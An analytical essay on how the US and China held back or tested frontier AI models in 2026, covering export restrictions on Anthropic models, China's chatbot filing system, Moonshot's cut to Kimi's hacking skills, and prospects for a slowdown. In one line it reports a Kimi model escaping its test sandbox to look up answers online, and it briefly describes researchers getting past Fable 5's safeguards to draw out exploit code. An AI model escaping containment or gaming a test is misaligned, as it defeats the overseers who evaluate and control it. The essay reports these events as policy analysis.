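In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic shared it only with selected partners, The Information reports. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. By the end of June, the US government was deciding which customers could try the newest American models.

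China did not yet have a model of this kind but could expect one soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Chinese labs six to twelve months behind Mythos, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The filing procedure keeps a chatbot from the public until officials are satisfied with it, so the CAC could probably use it to hold back a dangerous one. The procedure would be much less useful against a dangerous model whose developer publishes the weights. The CAC has not so far said that it wants to use the filing for either purpose.

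### What Washington did in June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

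A week later Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

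The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more coding requests that are harmless.

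The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the restriction.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience with GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release, as Quartz (2026) reports, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI complied with the request but objected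 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making such a process the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

| Measure | Legal basis | Trigger | What officials test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Executive order; voluntary for developers | A model's hacking ability | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to other partners |
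| US restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls; binding | A reported way around safeguards | The safeguards, old and new | 18 days |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | A preview of the model's abilities | The model's security | 13 days |
| China's generative AI filing | Article 17 of the Interim Measures, plus unwritten practice | A public service that could influence opinion | Mainly the content of answers | An estimated two to five months for a first filing |

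The American triggers all concern what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, while the Chinese trigger depends on whom a service reaches. The delays are not directly comparable either, because a Chinese company usually waits only for its first chatbot. The American delays were short, but they affected individual models when their abilities were newest.

The United States has no licensing system, yet within a month it kept three models from most of their users because of the harm they might do to computer networks. China has something close to a licence, but there is no public case of the CAC using it to hold back a model over that risk. The American procedure had weaknesses, though. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Commerce Department shut down a product over something that a much weaker model could also do. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases,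 but under a statute with clear technical criteria.

### The case for extending the filing

Hogue-Spears argued in August 2026 that Beijing would not need to improvise as Washington had. Companies already produce the evidence that the Chinese government requires before launch. Officials could extend the security assessment from a model's outputs to its capabilities without a new legal theory, but they would need standards that specify which capabilities trigger a review and what evidence developers must submit.

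Hogue-Spears proposes that the filing require companies to disclose a model's advanced hacking abilities and its ability to act autonomously, and that companies face stricter checks when they retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The proposal would also let the authorities attach conditions to a filing, such as a list of approved users. A powerful model would then probably go first to government agencies and trusted institutions, next to customers using a monitored interface, and last to consumers in a weaker version.

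The legal argument for using the filing system to hold back a dangerous public chatbot is sound. Article 17 requires a security assessment but does not limit what it covers, and the word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") is broad enough to include cyberattacks. The pass marks come from a standard, which is easier to revise than a regulation. TC260 took about four months to go from its first draft of the test criteria to the finished document, so a hacking test could follow within months of a decision to write one.

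It would be harder to widen the range of models that must file. A hacking model sold only to security companies is not a public service and has little to do with public opinion. To require a filing for it, Beijing would have to amend the Interim Measures, which seven agencies signed, or rely on officials' habit of reading "public" broadly.

### Could the CAC tell that a model was dangerous?

Extending the filing would help only if the testers could recognise a dangerous model. In July, ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about this in *Kimi and Xi*. Aqib Zakaria doubted that regulators check for hacking or biological abilities. If they don't, the government would learn that a model was exceptional only if the developer told it. Irene Zhang thought the written rules were a poor guide. She argued that the CAC is probably in close contact with the leading labs and likely knows something about a model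 before it comes out.

Both may be right, since hearing from a company that its model is good at hacking is different from measuring how good it is. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, by having it attack a simulated company network. NIST reports that Kimi completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The CAC has published nothing comparable about any model it has cleared.

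China does have people who could run such tests. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk notes that the Chinese state has long had a system for acquiring zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Specialists who can judge those flaws could also judge a model that finds them. But they are more likely to work for the security services than for provincial internet offices, which deal mainly with question banks and keyword lists. The technical objection is therefore mostly about which agency does the testing, and regulators could address it by using the filing process to refer unusually capable models to specialists elsewhere in the government.

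In July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help write the ministry's own safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre said existing frameworks did not meet current needs, but its benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard used for filings. It plans to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will include attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which would be useful against cyberattacks, but nothing in the published plan measures how much damage a model could do once someone has succeeded.

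### What the filing would miss

The procedure also covers only services, and a developer that publishes a model's weights is probably not providing one. Suppose Kapok, the invented company with a filed chatbot, trains a model that can break into a power company's network. Under an extended filing, Kapok reports this ability, and officials test the model and decide that only power companies may use it for the first three months. If the rules still apply only to services, Kapok can publish the weights on the first day, and anyone could then use the model despite the restriction. Registering the release with the commerce ministry would not close the gap, because registration involves no published safety test.

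Even the chatbot might avoid the test, because Kapok already has a filing. A hacking test that applies only to first filings would examine newcomers but miss the established labs, which are the most likely to build a dangerous model. This makes stricter checks after retraining the most important change Hogue-Spears proposes. They would also add the most delay, because labs would have to wait for every major version instead of only once.

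Hogue-Spears accepts that open weights would be the hardest decision for Beijing, because they are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad. The lack of a required test before publication is therefore partly a political choice. The government could require one, but it would then have to delay or refuse releases that it wants the rest of the world to adopt.

### Who would sign the approval?

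An official who clears a model shares the blame if someone later uses it to shut down a hospital, but can avoid that blame by asking for another month of testing. Ottinger expects this incentive to turn "evaluate first, release later" into endless evaluation. The filing process has no deadline, so officials can easily keep delaying.

Unlike the other two objections, this one suggests that the system would hold a dangerous model back for too long. That could still discourage Beijing from extending the filing. Leaders who want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones have good reason not to give cautious officials a power they would be afraid to stop using. But officials would also face pressure to allow the model's release. Zakaria notes that labs short of cash lose money every week they cannot sell a new model, and Ottinger thinks a widening American lead would eventually push officials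 to let the model be released.

The people advising those officials may not be neutral. Ottinger observes that everyone in China with the expertise to brief the government on a frontier model also has a stake in the AI race. A lab that wants to launch will tell the CAC that its model is safe, and a rival may call it unsafe out of self-interest.

### Three forecasts

ChinaTalk's writers imagined what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, uses a fictional model called GLM 6, from Zhipu, in three scenarios:

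- Release as usual: Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, and regulators notice its hacking ability afterwards.
- Staged access: ministries and large state companies use the model first to repair their own systems, then trusted private companies get it, and the public receives a weakened version much later.
- Secrecy: the state keeps the full model for itself, partly absorbs the lab and lets it publish only a weakened version.

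Each writer put probabilities on the three.

| Forecaster | Release as usual | Staged access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider, the newsletter's editor, reasoned that the benefits of publishing a powerful model, such as goodwill abroad and trouble for American companies, are diffuse, while the harms fall on a security state that doesn't want hacking tools to be widely available. He considered secrecy unlikely because he thinks Xi Jinping learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself.

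Zakaria came to think release as usual was more likely after Kimi K3 came out without any visible scrutiny. Two days after the launch, the Beijing Municipal Government advertised the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). But Zakaria also expected a lab with an exceptional model to ask regulators for informal approval, since a hasty release could bring a crackdown.

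Ottinger thought staged access was most likely because Glasswing had already shown how to do it, and because the Party wants Chinese developers to have good tools. Irene Zhang pointed instead to China's history of secret strategic projects. In the 1960s the country built whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide its defence factories, and a model would be easier to hide. Her main doubt was whether the state could staff a secret project. China has few star AI researchers, many of them have lived abroad, and the state may not trust them with secret work.

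By December 2026, the public record looked most like companies releasing models as usual. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 became available for download in October. Moonshot published a stronger version of Kimi two weeks later. The government did not limit either model to ministries or chosen companies.

These releases do not show whether the forecasts were right, because the forecasts were about a model at Mythos's level. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in June that China would have one before the end of the year. Moonshot said in October that its new Kimi was still behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. The security company Qihoo 360 claimed to have a Mythos-class system and to have limited it to a handful of organisations, but ChinaTalk's writers treated this as a publicity stunt.

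It is also hard to rule out that the state has secretly taken over a model, because a well-kept secret would leave no public evidence. The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is consistent with a takeover, but a shortage of chips and limits on distillation are enough to explain it.

### What officials have said, and what they require

In his July speech in Shanghai, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi called for new laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must "always remain under human control". The speech matters because Chinese agencies compete to carry out the top leader's statements, but it sets no rules for companies to follow. Irene Zhang assumes that Xi uses such speeches to set a general direction and does not send the CAC detailed instructions. Schneider was more sceptical about Xi's praise for openness, comparing the speech to one Xi gave at Davos in 2017,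 which promised an open China shortly before Beijing put economic pressure on South Korea.

The security services worry about Mythos, but they rank it below political risks. In a September article in the CAC's journal, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. He listed six major risks of AI, and the first was the danger to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If that order reflects the government's priorities, any new hacking test would supplement the political tests rather than replace any of them.

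The CAC has gone a little further with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In May, it and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The guidelines cover how to build and run agents, but do not set a result that an agent must achieve before launch.

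The AI law that officials have long promised could change this. Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency renewed the promise on 3 November, and 凤凰网 reports that the plans included safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety problems, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. These disclosures would supply some of the information the filing now lacks.

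Wang also promised to make compliance easier. Companies would get transition periods and official guidance, and regulators would set up industry-specific sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision and looser rules. Beijing could do all this and still stop a dangerous model, but a government preparing to hold back its best labs probably wouldn't start by giving them more time and room to experiment. Wang gave no date for a bill.

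Talks with Washington give Beijing another reason to develop a way to hold models back. Before Mythos revived the subject, the two governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

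Geopolitechs explains why the Americans want China to adopt similar controls. If only the United States reviews its strongest models before release, Chinese labs catch up while American ones wait, and criminals can get the same abilities by downloading a Chinese model. Many Chinese experts reply that China already has rules and that Washington should regulate its own companies first. They also worry that joint testing would let American intelligence examine Chinese models.

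An agreement would be hard to verify without such access, but even to keep an unverified promise, Beijing would need an agency responsible for stopping a release. The CAC is an obvious candidate for chatbots, and the commerce ministry for model weights. Neither has published a test of dangerous abilities that a model must pass.

### Moonshot weakens its own model

In the clearest case of a Chinese lab holding something back, the decision came from the company, Moonshot. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and through its API on 23 October 2026, and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. It said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability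 in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot compared several models on its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also an open model | 85.7% |
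| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solves well over twice as many as Kimi K3, the version from three months earlier. Without the cuts, Moonshot would have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and it gave up fewer than 10 of them. It also kept the model's general coding skills, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

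DeepSeek's score helps to explain what Moonshot meant by the frontier. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, and with them it is slightly worse. A company that follows this rule never releases the most dangerous downloadable model, but it can release a more dangerous one as soon as a rival has done so.

No published rule required Moonshot to do any of this. The filing does not test hacking ability, the Interim Measures probably do not cover a download, and the CAC's safety framework is voluntary. The export controls on hacking technology were still a draft, published only a week before the launch. Moonshot must have decided what to leave out of the training data before then.

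Moonshot may have known the controls were coming, because officials had been consulting leading AI companies about them since the summer. It also had other reasons to be careful. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, during a test, Kimi K3 had escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for trying out software, and gone online to find the answers. After that, looking responsible would help the company with regulators at home and customers abroad.

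After visiting Chinese labs, Ottinger had the impression that they would make their models only as safe as the law required. Moonshot did more than the law required, which somewhat lowered its model's score. But Moonshot itself chose the test, the limit and the size of the cut. DeepSeek's model scored higher on the same test and is available to download, and no Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to make a similar cut.

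## What does the record show about trading speed for control?

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI a few hours before the ceremony (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The version he signed two weeks later allowed 30 days of voluntary government testing instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026).

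China's record is relevant to this fear because its government began testing chatbots before launch at a time when Chinese companies were well behind. Some see this as proof that a state in a technology race will still accept delay. Others think that Beijing relaxes control once the drawbacks grow too large, or that it is strict only when it feels confident.

### Will a state in a race accept delay?

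The case for thinking so goes like this:

1. In 2023 China's leaders believed they were losing a technology race with the United States.
2. Their rules still delayed Chinese chatbots.
3. They chose that delay because they valued control over political content.
4. So a state in a technology race will sometimes accept delay for something it values.

China's leaders had good reason to think they were losing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 history from the Carnegie Endowment, describes ChatGPT as a shock to a government that had believed Chinese AI was roughly level with American AI. The United States had imposed controls on advanced chips only weeks earlier. The leaders did not yet know that the controls would prove fairly mild, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia would design new ones that complied with the rules.

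There is also good evidence that the approval process delayed releases. Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months for permission, which fits the estimate of about four months for Baidu. Other companies looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications.

It is harder to show that China's leaders chose the delay, because a government can also slow its companies by accident or without realising how much it is giving up. Some specialists warned at the time that the losses could be large.

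### How a warning from 2023 has aged

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that Americans had little to fear from regulating AI because China was in no position to overtake them. Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Shortly before the article appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the US Senate that regulation might let China move faster.

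The article blamed factors including a shortage of chips, a habit of copying foreign research, and censorship. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models were not allowed to count to ten because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 recalls the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Developers had only crude ways to stop a model from discussing a subject, so Toner, Xiao and Ding expected them to struggle to build chatbots that avoided forbidden topics and still answered most questions well.

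The estimate of the gap proved least accurate. DeepSeek released R1 less than 20 months later, and by 2026 American government testers estimated that one of its successors was about eight months behind. Chinese developers also found ways to censor politics without ruining a model's mathematics or coding. The concern about chips has proved much more accurate. American limits on computing power were still delaying flagship Chinese models in November 2026, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

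The article was more careful about regulation than a summary suggests, saying only that the Chinese approach "could prove a real impediment". It was discussing the April draft, which the CAC softened five weeks after the article appeared. That draft included a duty to verify all training data, and nobody knows what effect this would have had on Chinese AI. The rules that took effect delayed launches and drove some companies out of the field, so the warning was partly right about deployment, but it looks wrong about development, at least for the leading companies.

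In 2023 the argument was that the United States could safely regulate AI because China was weak. By 2026 Sheehan was giving Americans much the same advice for nearly the opposite reason, that China had regulated more heavily than anyone and largely caught up anyway.

This newer argument shows that strict rules and rapid progress can go together, but it doesn't show that the rules caused no delay. China might have caught up sooner without them. Sheehan does not credit the rules with China's success, and thinks capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation. The Chinese example is also limited, because an established company there apparently waits only once, for its first filing. A law that delayed every new version by three months could have had quite different results.

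### What would count as a sacrifice?

A state sacrifices speed when it accepts a delay it foresaw and could have avoided, and loses ground to rivals as a result. A country that is slow because it can't buy enough chips hasn't sacrificed speed, since it couldn't avoid the delay.

The content tests meet the first two conditions. The CAC kept Baidu and others waiting through the summer of 2023, after companies and scholars had complained about the draft, so it knew the consequences. It could easily have let chatbots open first and file afterwards instead, as the 2022 algorithm rules allow.

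The delay put Baidu at little disadvantage to its rivals, however. ChatGPT was not competing for Baidu's Chinese users, and by February 2023 officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to build it into their platforms, as Zhang notes. Baidu did lose some revenue and several months of feedback from ordinary users. The companies that abandoned generative AI may have been a bigger loss, but nobody can say what they would have built.

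The filing includes no test of dangerous capabilities, so there is no comparable delay to examine for frontier safety. Companies might still have delayed releases to run such tests themselves, but they publish little evidence of it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had a result available by launch.

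Those figures measure disclosure, and companies may test far more than they publish. Filing test results are not public either, so a model could pass every test and still count as having no disclosure. But a government that was giving up speed for frontier safety would probably want that known, especially while its leader was calling for AI safeguards abroad.

In July 2026, Trivium China described Beijing's hard line on importing Nvidia chips as part of a preference for long-term development over reaching the frontier quickly. Chinese labs are short of computing power, so turning away good chips should slow them down.

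| Source of delay | Did Beijing foresee it? | Could Beijing have avoided it? | Did it cost ground against rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content tests on first chatbots | Yes | Yes | A little |
| American limits on chips and distillation | Partly | Mostly not | Yes |
| Beijing's own limits on Nvidia imports | Presumably | Yes | Probably |
| Official tests of dangerous capabilities | No such delay | No such delay | No such delay |

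The import limits may therefore be better evidence than the chatbot rules that a state will accept delay in a race. But China probably accepts this delay to build its own chip industry, which would help it race later. Trivium China also says Beijing is willing to slow model releases, but does not name a release that Beijing slowed.

The argument supports only a modest conclusion, that Beijing accepted a delay of a few months in a protected market to keep control of political speech. We don't know how much more delay it would have accepted, because the delays never got much longer.

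### Does Beijing give way when control gets expensive?

A more sceptical argument starts from the government's interest in growth:

1. China's government wants its AI industry to grow quickly.
2. Strict control slows that growth.
3. When officials see the cost, they relax the control.
4. So a state in a race gives up control whenever it becomes costly.

Most of the evidence comes from Zhang. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, provides them with data and buys their products, so it would lose money and influence by regulating them harshly. The bureaucracy is also divided. Zhang calls the planning agency and the ministries for science and industry "countervailing forces" against the CAC. In January 2024 the industry ministry and six other bodies published a plan for breakthroughs in 100 technologies, many powered by AI, and the CAC did not sign it.

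The Carnegie Endowment history points to the order of signatures on the Interim Measures, which in China partly reflects each agency's influence. The planning agency signed second, right after the CAC. The softening of the 2023 draft fits this account well, as does the CAC's proposal that September to exempt most transfers of business data abroad from security assessments after companies complained.

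The government does not loosen control every time control hurts the economy, so the argument's "whenever" is too strong. The CAC relaxed its requirement on the accuracy of training data but barely changed the clause on political content. Between 2020 and 2022, the government also kept up a campaign against China's technology companies that, by Zhang's account, cost them more than $1 trillion in market value. It eventually eased off, but much later than it would have if it gave way at the first sign of economic harm.

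Zhang, who also doesn't make the stronger claim, describes a government that controls information strictly but is otherwise friendly to industry. Asia Society found a similar division in early 2024. The government insisted on checking services for political content before launch but left companies to audit their own systems for discrimination.

Officials may also have relaxed control because they decided they needed less of it, rather than because it slowed companies down. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, as the Carnegie Endowment history points out, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. According to Sheehan, regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of designing tests and reviewing results have made enforcement faster and more reasonable.

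The pass marks help distinguish between these explanations. If the Chinese government had been giving up control to save money, it would probably have let models give more forbidden answers. The 2025 national standard keeps nearly all the pass marks from 2024, while filing in Beijing has reportedly become twice as fast. This looks more like an effort to make control less burdensome than to abandon it.

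The export rules of October 2026 follow the same pattern. People around the world were already using DeepSeek when it completed its registration, as ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, and the formalities reportedly took less than a week. Officials gained a new point of control with very little burden on the companies, so the episode can't show what Beijing would do if the burden were heavy.

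Frontier safety fits the sceptical argument best, since Beijing has talked about the danger for years without making a company delay a release over it. Zhang, however, expected the government to act decisively once AI risks were "clear and present", and to hesitate while experts still disagreed about them. On this view, the government has held back more because the risks are uncertain than because controls would slow releases.

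Events in 2026 tested that prediction. The CAC had published its draft rules on chatbots less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. But China still had no required test for hacking ability eight months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public, even though China's minister of state security had named the model as a threat. Officials did respond, as the export draft covers some hacking technology, but they responded much faster to the risk of chatbots saying politically unacceptable things about the Party. This suggests that political risk gets priority even when another risk is fairly clear.

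### Does strictness follow confidence?

The Carnegie Endowment history tries to explain why Beijing is strict at some times and lenient at others. Its argument can be set out as follows:

1. When China's leaders feel technologically behind, or the economy is weak, they loosen control to get growth.
2. When they feel strong, they tighten it.
3. So the strictness of AI policy depends on their confidence and on the state of the economy.

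If this is right, other governments can learn little from a period of strict regulation about what China would do after falling behind. The history divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | High, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and synthetic media; campaign against technology companies |
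| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; more power for the planning agency |
| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak; investment in AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Labelling rules; closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The Interim Measures are evidence against the claim about loosening, because they are the most demanding of China's AI rules and the CAC wrote them when the country felt furthest behind. The Carnegie Endowment history argues that regulators at first followed their old habits and then softened the draft. That is reasonable, but even the softened version required companies to do much more than they had done during the crackdown.

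The economy does not explain the timing of regulation well in some periods. Growth was healthy before 2020, when there were few rules, and the crackdown began in the year of the pandemic slump. Technological confidence fits the dates better. But the government may also have left AI alone before 2020 because few people used the kinds of AI that worried it.

A larger problem is that the theory uses two causes to explain four periods, and it was developed after the outcome of each period was known. Testing it requires a new case, and 2026 is the first good one.

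The theory would probably have predicted a year of lenient regulation. American companies had regained some of their lead, which Sheehan thinks Mythos demonstrated, and by November a lack of chips was delaying Chinese models. The economy also looked weak. The main share index lost more than 9 per cent in under a month, and total government spending in June was 11.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, although Trivium China warns that the comparison exaggerates the fall.

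Beijing still tightened control. It campaigned against unfiled services, brought binding rules on AI companions into force and required companies to register exports of advanced models. Officials also made filing easier and promised automatic licences for open models, so the year was mixed rather than a general loosening like that of 2023.

A defender of the theory could say that China's leaders still felt strong, and that their own view of their position is what matters. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that by some measures Chinese models were as capable as American ones and cheaper to use. If Trivium China is right that Xi sees AI as a decade-long contest, being a few months behind might not worry him much. But this defence weakens the theory, because outsiders can't measure how confident Xi feels. They would have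 to infer his confidence from the strictness of the rules, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

It seems more likely that the theory is incomplete. Models became more dangerous in 2026, and a government might tighten its rules for that reason however confident it felt. Beijing's confidence probably does affect how it treats its companies, as the 2023 revisions suggest, but confidence alone was a poor predictor of its policy in 2026.

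### Profit, or a race that nobody can leave?

The Chinese case also bears on an argument about why companies develop dangerous AI so fast. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the race to develop AI was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and that regulation should shape what corporations do. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* quotes their reply.

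Others think competition alone is enough to cause a race, with or without profit. Each side might prefer that everyone slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports the remark.

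Most of China's AI developers are private, and Qian found that private companies dominate the filing records. State-owned companies and public laboratories play a smaller part, mainly in infrastructure and specialised products. China Telecom had five models on the list and China Mobile had three. China is therefore a test of whether a state can restrain private companies, but it doesn't show whether a state-run laboratory at the frontier would race.

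People who blame profit for rushed releases can fairly point out that the Chinese government made profit-seeking companies wait. It also removed much of the reward for rushing, because the first group of chatbots opened on the same day and none of those companies lost the Chinese market to another by waiting for permission. A regulator can keep companies from losing ground to each other by making them all wait, which no single company could do.

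Local governments, seeking growth and prestige, added to the pressure that profit created to move fast. They subsidise filings, and Qian notes that they cite the number of models as a sign of how innovative they are. They would presumably do the same if the laboratories were publicly owned, just as the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without pressure from shareholders.

Those who blame competition can reply that the filing requirement applies in a market that foreign chatbots can't freely enter. Chinese companies compete most directly with American rivals when they sell abroad or publish weights, and Beijing mostly lets them do both. We would expect this pattern if foreign competition limited how much a government could restrain its companies.

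The record is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. China delayed its companies in 2023 while it was behind, and the United States took two Anthropic models away from their users for 18 days in 2026 while it was ahead. Both restrictions were brief, but a government that could never risk its position in a race would not have imposed them.

Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model fits neither side's argument well. Profit alone doesn't explain why the company gave up an ability it could have sold. But Moonshot weakened the model only just enough to put it behind a rival's, so competition still seems to have influenced how far the company went.

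### Would a state that censors also agree to slow down?

Censorship and an international slowdown both make companies wait. The Party benefits from censoring Chinese chatbots whatever the United States does, but it would benefit from slowing the development of dangerous AI only if American companies slowed down too.

Suppose that Beijing values a slowdown by both countries at 10 points, and thinks that slowing down alone would cost it 20. If the alternative is worth nothing either way, it should agree only if it thinks the chance of American compliance is greater than two in three:

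10 × p > 20 × (1 − p), so p > 2/3

The numbers are invented, and in reality racing would have downsides of its own. But the calculation has to account for trust in the other side, which is irrelevant to a decision to censor Baidu.

The filing requirement delays public access to models, while a serious slowdown would have to limit training or the use of AI to build better AI. Checking a secret training run in another country would be far harder than checking a chatbot, which officials can do by asking it questions.

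If Beijing did agree to a slowdown, the powers and skills it has gained from content testing would help it enforce the agreement at home. Its record of censorship is therefore decent evidence that it could restrain Chinese companies, but weak evidence that it would want to.

Statements from 2026 are better evidence of what China wants, and they are mostly discouraging. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and said it would require China's cooperation. Castillo and Chan report that China's foreign ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Qi Xijia quotes Chinese experts who saw the proposal as a way to contain China.

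But it was a poor test of Beijing's willingness, because Amodei's essay also called for keeping advanced chips from China and warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A government could reject that package and still accept a fairer one. Less than two weeks later, Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The summit produced the channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but no agreement to slow down.

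By December, senior Chinese advisers were rejecting a slowdown on its merits. Gao Wen, who directs a major state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. Neither man decides government policy, but both were speaking at a public forum and probably stayed close to the official position.

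Gao did allow for restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has similar worries, and his latest proposals include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The two might agree about which systems to restrict but disagree about whether such systems are near enough to justify slowing down now.

Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. This would be an easy way to find out how serious Beijing is, since sharing accident reports is a much smaller concession than delaying a model. There has been little progress so far. According to Kanchwala, the status of the new talks and the incident channel is unclear, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who were expected to take the subject further, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting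 on it at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.
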